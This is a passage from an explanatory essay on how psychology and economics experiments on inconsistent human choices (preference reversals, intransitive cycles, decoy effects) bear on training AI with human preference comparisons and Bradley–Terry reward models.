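# Inconsistent Human Preferences as Noise or Adaptation, and What AI Could Learn from Them

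## Inconsistent choices and why they matter for training AI on preferences

Developers shape much of a modern chatbot's behaviour with human judgements. Once a language model has learned to continue text, they show people pairs of its answers, record which answer each person prefers, and train the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. The method suits qualities such as helpfulness or tact, which people find hard to write down as rules but fairly easy to recognise. It also relies on the assumption that people's choices reflect preferences stable enough to learn.

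Psychologists and economists have been testing that idea since the 1950s, mostly with gambles and consumer goods, and have found that people's choices often contradict one another. AI research still relies heavily on preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. What an AI system could learn from inconsistent people depends on why they are inconsistent. The contradictions might be noise around sound values or a by-product of strategies that serve people well.

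### Four coherence norms

Coherence norms are rules that a person's choices should agree with one another. Four of them come up again and again in the experiments.

Transitivity requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The psychologist Amos Tversky found violations in 1969 using a series of five gambles, which ran in small steps from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) recounts that some participants chose the bigger prize when two gambles were next to each other in the series, because the odds looked nearly alike. They chose the better odds when offered the first and last gambles, so their preferences formed a cycle. Tversky had picked these participants because they had already behaved inconsistently, and such cycles are fairly rare.

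Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that a person's preference between A and B stay the same whatever else is on offer. Adding a decoy option can change that preference. Suppose a shopper is torn between a six-pound laptop with a 15-inch screen and a three-pound laptop with a 13-inch screen. The shop then adds a third laptop, also with a 13-inch screen, that weighs three and a half pounds. It is heavier than the three-pound laptop and no better in any other way, yet adding it makes people more likely to pick the three-pound laptop. Experimenters have found the same effect with gambles, job applicants and political candidates.

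Invariance to description requires that two descriptions of the same options produce the same preference. In the standard counterexample, a disease will kill 600 people if officials do nothing, and they must choose between two programmes. Most people would rather save 200 for certain than take a one-third chance of saving all 600. When the same programmes are described in terms of deaths (400 for certain, or a two-thirds chance of 600), most people prefer the gamble.

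Invariance to method of asking, or procedure invariance, requires that every fair way of eliciting preferences rank the options in the same order. Someone who would choose A over B should also demand a higher price for A than for B. *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 2006) describes a substantial body of evidence against this requirement. Its classic violation matters for AI training because developers also have more than one way of asking people what they prefer.

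### The preference reversal experiment

One bet, called the P bet, gives a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1. Another, the $ bet, gives an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50. Their average payoffs are almost equal, at $3.86 and $3.85. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked people to choose between bets like these and later to price each bet by itself.

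In their first experiment, 173 male undergraduates, playing for imaginary stakes, chose from pairs of bets and then, after about an hour of other work, named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two kinds of bet about equally often but put the higher price on the $ bet 88 percent of the time. Of these students, 127 reversed every time they chose the P bet, later asking more for the $ bet, and 144 never made the opposite reversal of choosing the $ bet and pricing the P bet higher. The students rated their preferences just as strong when they reversed as when they were consistent, so they were not indifferent between the bets.

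The pair above comes from the third experiment, where Lichtenstein and Slovic stated the bets in points that converted to money. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) give the dollar version. Fourteen students made every choice and set every price three times, and heard their earlier answers before giving a final one. Honest pricing was the best policy because the experimenter spun a roulette wheel to get an offer, bought the bet at that offer if it matched or beat the student's price, and otherwise let the student play. Six students still made the predicted reversal at every opportunity, and five made it sometimes. Across all answers, students who had chosen the P bet priced the $ bet higher 56 percent of the time, while those who had chosen the $ bet priced the P bet higher only 11 percent of the time. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* later reported the same pattern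 among gamblers playing for real money at a Las Vegas casino.

Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether carelessness could explain the reversals. Let p be the probability that a person truly prefers the P bet, and suppose people report the opposite of their true preference with one probability when choosing and another when pricing. The observed answers then determine p(1 − p), which can never exceed 0.25. In all three experiments the value was above 0.25, so no such p exists. Even at p = 0.5, the closest possible case, the two kinds of reversal should be equally common, but in the first experiment they made up 42.5 and 3.1 percent of all answers. This rules out random slips around a single order of preference that governs both tasks. It doesn't rule out lopsided errors, which are plausible here because nobody will ask much more than $4 for the P bet, while a price for the $ bet can be much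 too high.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price bets in a different way from how they choose between them. When pricing a bet, people start from the prize and adjust downwards, usually too little. When choosing, they have no such starting point, and the odds and possible losses count for more. Their second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, fits this explanation well. The bigger the loss in the $ bet compared with its partner, the more people chose the P bet (a correlation of 0.82), but losses made no difference to how people priced the two bets. The ratio between the two prizes correlated with prices (0.55) but not with choices (−0.03).

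Lichtenstein and Slovic also kept a transcript of an interview with one student who reversed on exactly this pair. He had chosen the P bet all three times, but his final prices were 400 points for the P bet and 550 for the $ bet. Lichtenstein took him through what economists call a money pump, in which he buys the $ bet for 550 points, swaps it for the P bet he prefers, sells that for 401, and ends up 149 points poorer and able to repeat the cycle. He saw the problem at once but couldn't identify which of his answers was wrong. He said that a price below 400 for the $ bet would not have been his real price, and that he would not have been happier playing the $ bet.

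### How RLHF turns comparisons into a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the standard way of training a model on preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the process. Developers first fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers. They then collect comparisons, in which people choose between two answers to the same prompt. They use the comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score meant to predict what people prefer. Finally, they optimise the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Newer methods such as direct preference optimisation skip the separate reward model but keep the rule that connects scores to choices.

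That rule is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, and r is the score. When the scores are equal, each answer has a 50 percent chance of being chosen. An answer that scores 1 point higher has a 73 percent chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88 percent chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible.

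Bradley–Terry makes strong assumptions about a person. Each answer has one score, which doesn't change with the rival answer, the wording or the method of asking. The person obeys all four coherence norms apart from random slips, which become rarer as the gap between scores widens. Gaps also add up, so a person who picks A over B 73 percent of the time, and B over C equally often, must pick A over C 88 percent of the time. Rieskamp and colleagues describe three gambles where people picked A over B 59 percent of the time and B over C 72 percent of the time. Bradley–Terry then requires about 79 percent for A over C, but the actual figure was 51. B and C had similar odds, which probably led people to give more weight to the difference between their prizes than they did in the other pairs.

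In the real-money experiment, students chose the P bet 57 percent of the time, so a reward model trained on their choices would score it 0.29 above the other bet. They priced the P bet higher only 30 percent of the time, so a reward model trained on the order of their prices would score it 0.86 below. Both models would fit their data. Collecting more answers would make each model's estimate more precise without bringing the two closer together, so the developer would unintentionally determine which bet scored higher by choosing how to ask.

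Something similar happens with AI feedback. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people judge answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot, both by rating single answers from 1 to 7 and by picking the better of two. The two methods disagreed in 59 percent of 500 comparisons. In most of those disagreements, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. When both produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time.

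The mismatch also affected the trained systems. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on pairwise picks, then used each to select the best of 64 candidate answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo supplied both sets of training labels because the team had too few from humans. When human judges compared the results side by side with a reference model's answers, the system trained on picks had improved its win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When the judges gave ratings instead, the gains were 4.3 points for the system trained on picks and 5.0 for the one trained on ratings. The models are several generations out of date, and a gap of less than a point is weak evidence of a reversal, but the system trained on picks clearly lost its lead when the judging method changed.

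### One person's inconsistency and disagreement between people

In Bansal and colleagues' pairwise task, a fourth annotator agreed with the majority of three others only 62.7 percent of the time, counting a tie against a winner as half agreement. Annotators who disagree that much would produce some mismatch between ratings and picks even if each of them were perfectly consistent.

Pooled data can show nearly any inconsistency even when each person is consistent. Suppose Ann prefers A to B to C, Ben prefers B to C to A, and Cleo prefers C to A to B. Each person's preferences are transitive, but in their pooled comparisons A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. Rieskamp and colleagues give a similar case for independence of irrelevant alternatives. Half the buyers in a market care about comfort and choose a luxury car, and half care about price and choose a cheap one. When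 a second cheap car arrives, it takes half of the first cheap car's buyers, so the luxury car now outsells the first cheap car two to one, though no one's preferences have changed. The 59, 72 and 51 percent from the gambles above were also group figures, and consistent people with different preferences could have produced them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* points out that transitivity applies to a person's preferences at a single moment, so someone who preferred tea last year and prefers coffee now has not violated it.

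Disagreement between people and inconsistency within one person call for different remedies in training. Disagreement raises the question of whose preferences should count. Inconsistency, the subject here, would remain even if the AI system served only one person. Telling them apart requires data in which the same person answers several related questions, and ordinary RLHF datasets are poorly suited to this. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that pairwise comparisons alone are not enough to identify which types of annotator produced a pooled dataset.

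### Two replies and the idea of a learnable target

According to the noise reply, people have coherent values and express them with random error. Such error is common. Rieskamp and colleagues report that when people see the same pair of gambles twice, and the two gambles have about equal expected value, they switch their answer roughly a quarter of the time. If random error explains all the inconsistency, a developer can collect more answers and the mistakes will cancel out. RLHF usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which is one version of the noise reply (others differ on where the randomness enters), so it already assumes that inconsistency is noise. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that people's departures from the ideal are systematic, so collecting more answers won't cancel them out.

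The ecological reply holds that inconsistent choices come from strategies that work well in the environments people face, and that textbook consistency is the wrong test of them. A shopper who sees two laptops with small screens and one with a large screen may reasonably guess that most buyers are happy with small ones, in which case the seemingly useless third laptop was informative. Lichtenstein and Slovic made a similar suggestion about their own participants. Starting from the prize and adjusting is quick, and it may do little harm outside a laboratory designed to exploit it. Whether inconsistency does people much harm outside the laboratory is an empirical question. If the ecological reply is right, though, collecting more answers of the same kind would only show more precisely how a strategy behaves in an annotation task, which may be very different from the setting it suits.

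The replies can be compared by whether they give a training method a learnable target, meaning something that exists beyond a single answer, that developers can infer from data they can obtain, and that the person would want served. Something can easily meet some of these conditions and fail others. The student with the two bets may have had a true order of preference, but his choices implied one order and his prices the opposite, and nothing in his answers showed which to trust. The habit of overpricing long shots exists and is regular enough for a model to learn almost perfectly, but few people would want an assistant that served it by selling them long shots. These three conditions are the test for every theory, experiment and dataset in the later sections.

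## Statistical models of coherent values expressed with error

Explaining inconsistent choices as noise doesn't specify where the randomness comes in. Someone who picks x over y one day and y over x the next may have misread a question, or may have wanted different things on the two days. Psychologists and economists use three main models of such behaviour. The random utility model represents a person's values as a set of scores, the true-and-error model as a single ordering, and the random preference model as several orderings that apply at different times. A developer who wants to learn someone's values needs to know which of these to look for, but the same answers can often fit more than one model.

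### A fixed score plus noise

In a random utility model, every option has a fixed score u. When a person compares two options, a random disturbance ε shifts each score, and she picks whichever total is higher:

x beats y when u(x) + ε(x) > u(y) + ε(y)

Her values are the scores, and how often she errs depends on the distribution of ε. If ε follows a bell curve, this is the model that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published in 1927. If ε follows an extreme-value distribution (a lopsided relative of the bell curve) and is independent across options, this is the Bradley–Terry model used in RLHF. In both models, she errs more often when two scores are closer, so her error rate can be used to estimate how much better one option is than another.

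The weak point is the assumption that people make more errors when two options are closer in value. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum gives a counterexample in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (2021). He imagines someone who can't decide between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome and picks each half the time. Offered Rome or Rome plus one dollar, she always takes the dollar. Offered Paris or Rome plus one dollar, she still picks each about half the time. Bradley–Terry can't reproduce this pattern. If she takes the dollar 99 percent of the time, the dollar must add 4.6 to Rome's score. Since Rome and Paris have the same score, the model predicts that she would also choose Rome plus a dollar over Paris 99 percent of the time.

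The traveller's choices are sensible. How often people waver depends on how easy two options are to compare, as well as on how far apart they are in value. An annotator who sees two chatbot answers that differ by one typo will pick the clean one nearly every time, just as the traveller takes the extra dollar. The same annotator may waver between two good answers that take different approaches. A reward model fitted to both kinds of comparison would overstate how much the typo matters.

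Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi (2026), in *What Does Structural Noise Measure?*, use portfolio choices from four studies to show that the noise term also absorbs any systematic behaviour that the fitted family of scores cannot represent. A developer who fits the wrong kind of score may therefore conclude that a person is choosing erratically when she is following a rule.

### One ordering plus slips

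The true-and-error model assumes that a person has one fixed set of preferences, without assigning scores to the options. On each choice, she reports the opposite of what she prefers with probability e, which is below one half. This probability can differ from pair to pair and need not depend on how closely matched the two options are. Birnbaum traces the idea to Lichtenstein and Slovic's test of whether carelessness could explain preference reversals.

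Suppose Nora's true preference order is x, y, z and she makes errors in 20 percent of her choices. That rate is high but not absurd. Birnbaum (2011) notes in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* that people who lift a 100-gram gold coin and a 105-gram one, once each, have about a 20 percent chance of judging the lighter one heavier, even though they would prefer more gold.

Nora answers three questions once each: x or y, y or z, x or z. She gets all three right 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2 percent of the time. There are two ways for her to produce a cycle:

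- She slips only on x against z, and so picks x over y, y over z, and z over x. The probability is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128.
- She slips on the other two questions and gets x against z right. The probability is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032.

So a person with coherent values contradicts herself in 16 percent of runs. In another 32.8 percent, she gives a transitive but wrong order, such as y, x, z. Counting cycles therefore misses about two thirds of the runs in which she makes an error.

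A developer can solve the problem by asking each question several times and taking the majority answer. With five repetitions, the majority is right 94 percent of the time, and with eleven, 99 percent. The method works for any error rate below one half, but at 45 percent it takes more than 500 repetitions to reach 99 percent accuracy. It also requires that Nora's preference order stay the same while she answers and that her errors be independent. If she remembers an early mistake and repeats it to be consistent, asking again gives the developer no new information.

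A Bradley–Terry model would recover the order of Nora's preferences but not how often she picks each option. She picks the better option 80 percent of the time in every pair. The best-fitting scores predict 73 percent for x over y and for y over z, and 87 percent for x over z, because the model treats the gap between x and z as the sum of the two smaller gaps. The sizes of the gaps are an artefact of the model, but they still affect training, which balances gains in score against a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

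A developer can estimate Nora's error rate, e, without knowing her preference order. If she answers the same question twice in one sitting, her answers disagree when she slips exactly once, which has probability 2e(1 − e). If they disagree 18 percent of the time, for example, her error rate is 10 percent. Rieskamp and colleagues report that people switch about a quarter of the time when choosing between similar gambles. That would mean an error rate of about 15 percent if every switch came from a slip. This estimate doesn't assume that the person's true preferences are transitive, so researchers can use the model to test whether they are.

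### A mixture of orderings

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, describe Jim, a doctoral student who meets his adviser three times a week and offers her a choice of two places each time. She picks the alumni centre (A) over the business library (B) 20 times out of 30, the library over the coffee shop (C) 20 times out of 30, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times out of 30. Jim begins to doubt her rationality. She explains that she always picks the place nearer to where she has just taught. Her order is ABC on Mondays, when she teaches beside the alumni centre, BCA on Wednesdays and CAB on Fridays. Her preferences are transitive at every meeting, and none of her choices is a mistake.

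In the random preference model, a person makes each choice using an ordering drawn at random from several transitive ones. If the orderings xyz, yzx and zxy are equally likely, the person chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x, each with probability 2/3. This is the same cycle as in the pooled answers of Ann, Ben and Cleo, but within one person.

These choices break weak stochastic transitivity, the rule that if x is chosen over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, then x is chosen over z at least half the time. Here x is chosen over z only a third of the time. The rule matters for reward models, which give each option a single score. In *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), the same three authors point out that the rule holds exactly when a single score can order every pair as the majority of choices does. When the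 rule fails, every score gets at least one pair backwards or ties it.

Bradley–Terry fails for a related reason. Under that model, the log-odds of choosing x over y equal the difference between their scores. Around the cycle from x to y to z and back to x, these differences must sum to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once. The observed log-odds are ln 2 at every step and sum to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08. The best fit gives all three options the same score. Each option wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, so it wins half overall, as equal scores predict. The resulting reward model would be identical to one trained on somebody who flipped a coin every time, and more data wouldn't change it.

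Mixtures of transitive orderings do obey a different rule, the triangle inequality:

p(x,y) + p(y,z) − p(x,z) ≤ 1

Here p(x,y) is the probability of choosing x over y. For a single ordering, each probability is either 1 or 0. If the ordering puts x above y and y above z, it must also put x above z, so the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If it puts only one of the first two pairs in that order, or neither, the sum still can't exceed 1. A mixture is an average of such orderings, so its sum can't exceed 1 either. Jim's adviser is exactly at the limit, with 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1.

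With up to five options, a mixture of preference orderings could have produced a set of choice probabilities if and only if they satisfy the triangle inequality for every triple. With six or more, additional conditions are needed. The full list for eight options has at least 488 million inequalities, so checking them all for a chatbot's answers is impractical.

In this model the person's values are a collection of orderings and how often each applies. Choice proportions usually don't determine that collection. Suppose someone chooses each of three options, x, y and z, half the time against each of the others. She might alternate between the orders xyz and zyx, or between xzy and yzx. Both produce the same proportions, but y is never her favourite in the first case and is her favourite half the time in the second.

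The random preference model is also closely related to random utility. The 2010 paper restates a 1960 theorem by Henry Block and Jacob Marschak. If the disturbances in a random utility model can take any form, including correlated ones, then random utility models without exact ties produce the same choice probabilities as mixtures of orderings. Jim's adviser could therefore be described as having a fixed score for each place plus a disturbance that depends on which building she is in, so we can't tell from her choice proportions whether her Friday answers are noise or values.

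### The dispute between Regenwetter and Birnbaum

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober compare Jim's adviser with Bob's and conclude that only the rationality of Bob's adviser is in doubt. Bob's adviser picks A over B 90 percent of the time, B over C 90 percent, and A over C 70 percent. No mixture of orderings can produce these rates, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which exceeds the limit of 1, even though he seems the more consistent of the two advisers. If he were choosing by distance, he would have to pick A over C at least 80 percent of the time.

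Ten years later Birnbaum used the same percentages to make the opposite point. A person who always ranks the options A, B, C would produce them by making errors on 10 percent of the choices in each of the first two pairs and 30 percent in the last. Each adviser is coherent under one model and incoherent under the other.

| | Jim's adviser | Bob's adviser |
|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C, A over C | 67%, 67%, 33% | 90%, 90%, 70% |
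| Weak stochastic transitivity | Broken | Holds |
| Triangle inequality | Holds, at the limit | Broken |
| One transitive order plus slips | Impossible with error rates below one half | Fits, with slips of 10%, 10% and 30% |
| Mixture of transitive orderings | Fits | Impossible |

Both sides reject weak stochastic transitivity as a test of whether a person's preferences are transitive, and both think the published evidence for intransitive preferences is thin. They disagree about what test should replace weak stochastic transitivity.

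Regenwetter and colleagues object to explaining variable choices as errors. Many people choose x over y close to half the time. If that is error, they misreport their own preference almost as often as they report it correctly, and it seems more natural to suppose that their preferences change. Their method also needs far less data. Five options make 10 pairs, so a researcher estimates 10 proportions, whereas a study of complete patterns of answers has to deal with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns. Using only three options makes the test too easy, since six of the eight possible patterns are transitive, compared with 120 of the 1,024 for five options.

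Birnbaum replies that the triangle inequality has the same flaw as the rule it replaced, because it uses only the proportions and ignores which answers a person gave together. He imagines someone who answers the three questions in each of 100 sessions. In 66 sessions she picks A over B, B over C and C over A. In the other 34 she makes the opposite choices. Her answers are intransitive in every session, yet her proportions are 66, 66 and 34 percent, which are nearly the same as those of Jim's adviser and satisfy the triangle inequality. *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (Birnbaum, 2020) gives another example, which passes both tests even though one third of the people have cyclic preferences in one direction, one third have them in the other, and only the remaining third have transitive preferences. It seems to me to follow logically that proportions alone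 cannot show whether preferences are transitive.

Birnbaum also objects that a pure mixture leaves no room for mistakes. Some people choose a gamble with equal chances of $84 and $10 over one with equal chances of $95 and $12. Under the random preference model, they must have momentarily wanted less money. Under the true-and-error model, a person whose answers to this question change 18 percent of the time between two askings has an error rate of 10 percent, so a researcher should expect her to choose the worse gamble by mistake one time in ten.

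The sharpest disagreement is about whether a person's answers are independent. Regenwetter and colleagues' statistical test treats every answer as a fresh draw from the person's orderings. That assumption is doubtful even in their own example, where Jim's adviser would give the same answer if he asked her twice on the same Monday to choose between A and B. Fresh draws would agree only 5/9 of the time. Birnbaum reports that real participants' repeated answers are also linked, but Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Reply*, dispute the statistical tests behind some of his evidence.

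Preferences may also drift. Birnbaum gives the example of a person whose sensitivity to probabilities changes slowly during an experiment with five gambles like Tversky's, labelled from A (the best odds) to E (the biggest prize). Her preference order starts as ABCDE, becomes BCADE and then DCEBA, and ends as EDCBA. Her preferences are transitive throughout, but her answers at the beginning and end of the experiment reflect opposite orders.

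Birnbaum's method has its own weakness, because it assumes that a person's preferences don't change within a session. Suppose someone's preferences are always cyclic, but the cycle reverses between her second and third answers. She picks A over B and B over C under the first cycle, then A over C under the reversed one, so her answers look transitive. Birnbaum treats the assumption as an approximation, and cites simulations in which his test of transitivity still gave the correct result when the assumption was false.

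How a developer should treat a minority answer depends on the choice of model. Nora picks y over x one time in five by mistake, and she would want the developer to ignore those answers. Jim's adviser picks B over A one time in three because she wants B on Wednesdays, and an assistant that ignored those answers would send her across campus. Collecting more answers would give the developer a better estimate of Nora's order, but in the adviser's case it would only confirm that each of the three proportions is two thirds.

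The adviser's rule is easy to learn if the data include where she is teaching, since a reward model can give the same place a different score in a different context. If nothing in the data explains why her ranking changes, a developer can learn at most how often each ordering applies. That wouldn't help here, because each place is her first, second and third choice equally often.

People probably both make errors in expressing their preferences and change their minds. Regenwetter and colleagues leave a hybrid of the two models as an open question, and Birnbaum's model, which allows true preferences to change between sessions, already comes close to one. Based on his model, a developer can test for both fairly easily by asking the same question twice in one sitting and again on another day. Disagreement within a sitting measures error, and any extra disagreement between days suggests that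 preferences have changed. Neither can be measured from a dataset that records each comparison only once.

### Nearly transitive choices without an ordering

In all of these models, a person who is mostly transitive has one or more orderings underlying her choices. Rubinstein and Segal (2012), in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, study someone who prefers more money to less but has no ranking of the gambles she compares. For each comparison, she makes a new random draw of one possible outcome from each gamble and picks the gamble with the higher outcome.

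Rubinstein and Segal prove that, for any three gambles with no outcomes in common, this procedure produces a cycle at most 8/27 of the time, or about 30 percent. The worst case uses these gambles:

- A pays 4 with probability 1/3 and 1 otherwise.
- B pays 3 with probability 2/3 and 0 otherwise.
- C always pays 2.

A beats B with probability 5/9, B beats C with probability 2/3, and C beats A with probability 2/3. The chance of that cycle is 5/9 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 20/81, and the chance of the reverse cycle is 4/9 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 4/81. The total is 8/27, so even in the worst case the answers are transitive about 70 percent of the time. Someone who draws a fresh ordering for each comparison can be intransitive slightly more often, with a maximum probability of 1/3, which the equal mixture of the orderings xyz, yzx and zxy reaches.

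Small changes to the procedure make her look even more coherent. If she remembers the outcome she drew in one comparison and reuses it in the next, the maximum rate of cycles falls to 1/4. If someone else also orders the comparisons to avoid cycles, it falls to 1/16 for gambles with two outcomes each. Rubinstein and Segal conclude that a low rate of cycles doesn't prove that people have fixed transitive preferences and make occasional mistakes.

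The test is harder to pass with more options. When the gambles are equally good, her comparisons become almost certain to contain a cycle as the number of gambles grows. But she can look coherent over any number of gambles if their usual outcomes are far enough apart. Suppose gamble A pays $11 with 99 percent probability and otherwise loses $10,000, and gamble B pays $10 for certain. She picks A 99 percent of the time, and a reward model trained on her choices would score it 4.6 points higher, even though A loses about $89 on average. Her choices are easy to learn and would serve her badly, as would the habit of overpricing long shots.

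## Repeated-choice experiments that separate noise from real inconsistency

People who rank options consistently can still make mistakes that produce a cycle, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. The choices of people with no ranking can also look consistent. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by asking each question once, so they ask the same people the same questions many times. They still disagree about how much inconsistency remains after accounting for error.

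### Tversky's cycles and the reanalyses

May (1954) found the earliest systematic evidence of cyclic choices by asking people to choose between hypothetical marriage partners described by intelligence, looks and wealth. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, point out that the cycles appeared in the group's combined choices, as they did for Ann, Ben and Cleo, so they are not evidence that any one person was inconsistent.

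Tversky's 1969 study was the first to report cycles within individuals. He screened 18 students and kept eight whose choices already looked inconsistent. Each chose between every pair of five gambles 20 times, with other choices in between. Almost all broke weak stochastic transitivity at least once.

Iverson and Falmagne (1985) objected to Tversky's statistics. If someone is indifferent between two gambles and chooses by tossing a coin, there is about a one in four chance that they will pick a given gamble at least 12 times out of 20. Small majorities like this can form a cycle by chance. When Iverson and Falmagne accounted for that, only one of Tversky's participants violated transitivity significantly.

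Later teams reproduced Tversky's basic pattern, but better statistical methods weakened the evidence that people's preferences are cyclic. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) fitted a true-and-error model to choices among five gambles of Tversky's kind and found few people with cyclic preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalyzed Tversky's data and data from more than 20 other studies, some on animals, and found violations of the triangle inequality no more often than the roughly 5 percent their test would produce by chance. Both findings count against widespread cycles, although the triangle inequality can miss people whose preferences really are cyclic.

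Nora's preferences are perfectly transitive, but her random slips produce one cycle four times as often as its reverse. Another line of research, which predicted which way cycles should run, was therefore wrong to argue that cycles can't be random if people choose x over y, y over z and z over x much more often than the reverse. Sopher and Gigliotti (1993) repeated an experiment that had found lopsided cycles and could explain the results with transitive preferences plus errors. Regenwetter and colleagues note that this explanation needed some error rates above 25 percent, which is high.

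### Cycles in a few individuals

Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed gambles to catch people who pick whichever option is more likely to pay more. In one of their 11 sets, each gamble has three equally likely outcomes:

- X pays £15, £15 or £3.
- Y pays £10 whatever happens.
- Z pays £27, £5 or £5.

X pays more than Y two times in three, Y pays more than Z two times in three, and Z pays more than X five times in nine. Someone who always picks the option more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a cycle, taking X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. One hundred people made every choice twice. Some of their choices formed cycles, but more of these ran opposite to the predicted direction.

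In Birnbaum's 2020 reanalysis with the true-and-error model, an estimated 11 percent of true preference patterns were the predicted cycle and about 18 percent were the opposite cycle. The evidence for cycles was statistically significant in four of the 11 sets. So Birnbaum and Butler agreed that the gambles had produced real violations of transitivity, but the rule that inspired the design didn't explain most of them.

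Data from 100 people answering twice can't show whether a few people are always cyclic or many are cyclic now and then. Birnbaum therefore retested the four sets with the most cycles. In April 2020, 24 undergraduates made each choice 60 times over the internet, twice in each of 30 short sessions. He excluded two who had answered more or less at random. The rest typically made the same choice both times within a session in 90 percent of cases.

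Seven of the 22 had significantly cyclic preferences at least part of the time. Three of the seven followed the cycle that Butler and Pogrebna's rule predicts, and four followed the opposite one. Some of these people were remarkably steady:

- Participant 12 followed the predicted cycle an estimated 95 percent of the time, and was the only person whose choices fitted the rule throughout.
- Participant 17 gave the same cycle on 110 of 120 occasions for two of the sets, and a transitive order on 113 of 120 occasions for the other two.
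- Participant 20 gave mixed answers for about 21 sessions and then settled into the predicted cycle, without a single exception in the last eight sessions.

Random slips can't explain a run like participant 20's. But this participant's choice proportions over all 30 sessions satisfy the triangle inequality in all four sets, so a researcher who looked only at proportions would have called the preferences transitive.

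Still, 20 of the 22 people were transitive most of the time, and 14 showed signs of changing their preferences during the experiment. A developer would be roughly right to assume that most people in this study had one or more transitive orders and made some errors. Participant 12 was an exception, because more data would only make that person's cycle clearer.

Birnbaum also included questions with an obviously better answer, to check that people were paying attention. One was a choice between a gamble that paid $10, $10 or $7, depending on the colour of a marble, and another that paid $12, $12 or $8, which was more whatever the colour. Two participants who gave the same answer to repeated questions 99 percent of the time chose the worse gamble every time, apparently because they always picked the option with the smaller spread. Treating their repeated answers as true preferences would imply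 that they wanted less money.

### Using response times to identify preferences

Repetition alone can't rule out every kind of error, because someone might make a mistake on a particular question more than half the time. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues add data on how long each choice took. Decades of experiments show that people make more errors and take longer to choose when they are close to indifferent, so errors should tend to be slow.

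Their model gives each pair of options a strength of preference, v(x,y), which is positive if the person prefers x. If the preferences are transitive, v(x,y) is a difference between two scores, u(x) − u(y). Otherwise it can be any number, so cycles are possible. Each time the person chooses, noise that averages zero shifts this strength to a momentary value T. The person chooses x if T is positive and y if it is negative, and chooses faster the further T is from zero.

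The test is that, for every deadline t,

p(x,y) × F(x,y)(t) ≥ p(y,x) × F(y,x)(t)

Here p(x,y) is the proportion of times the person chose x over y, and F(x,y)(t) is the share of those choices that took no longer than t. The person prefers x if, for every time t, they chose x within t at least as often as they chose y.

The proof is short. Choosing x before the deadline means that T was above some threshold c, and choosing y before it means that T was below −c. If the test holds at every deadline, T is at least as likely to be above c as below −c, for every c. The average of T can be written as

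v(x,y) = ∫₀^∞ [P(T > c) − P(T < −c)] dc

and nothing inside the integral is ever negative, so v(x,y) can't be negative either. The noise drops out because it averages zero. It needn't be symmetric, and it can differ from pair to pair.

A revealed transitivity violation is a cycle in which every pair passes this test, so that the person prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, with at least one of these preferences strict. Transitive preferences can't produce such a cycle, because the strength of each preference is a difference between two scores, and these differences must add up to zero around a cycle.

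The test avoids a false alarm with Jim's adviser, who always chooses the nearest meeting place. Suppose her preference for the nearest place over the farthest is twice as strong as her preference between two places next to each other in her ranking. On Mondays and Fridays, the alumni centre ranks just above the library, so she picks the alumni centre. On Wednesdays, the library is next door and the alumni centre is the farthest option, so she picks the library. She chooses the library less often but more quickly, so it leads at short deadlines and the test finds no preference either way.

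The example also shows that the method depends on stronger preferences producing faster choices. If she took equally long over every choice, the alumni centre would lead the library at every deadline, the library would lead the coffee shop, and the coffee shop would lead the alumni centre, so the test would report a cycle that isn't there. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues write that no model with transitive preferences and noise can explain a revealed violation. That is true of models in which the noise averages zero and stronger preferences produce faster choices. A great deal of evidence supports the second assumption as a general tendency, but the method needs it to hold for each person and each pair of options.

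### Results from two datasets

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the test to two existing experiments in which every gamble had a single prize. Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro (2015) had 60 people choose one gamble from each of 20 pairs, 12 times in each of four conditions that varied the display and the time limit. Kalenscher and colleagues (2010) had 30 people in a brain scanner choose one gamble from each of ten pairs, 20 times per pair.

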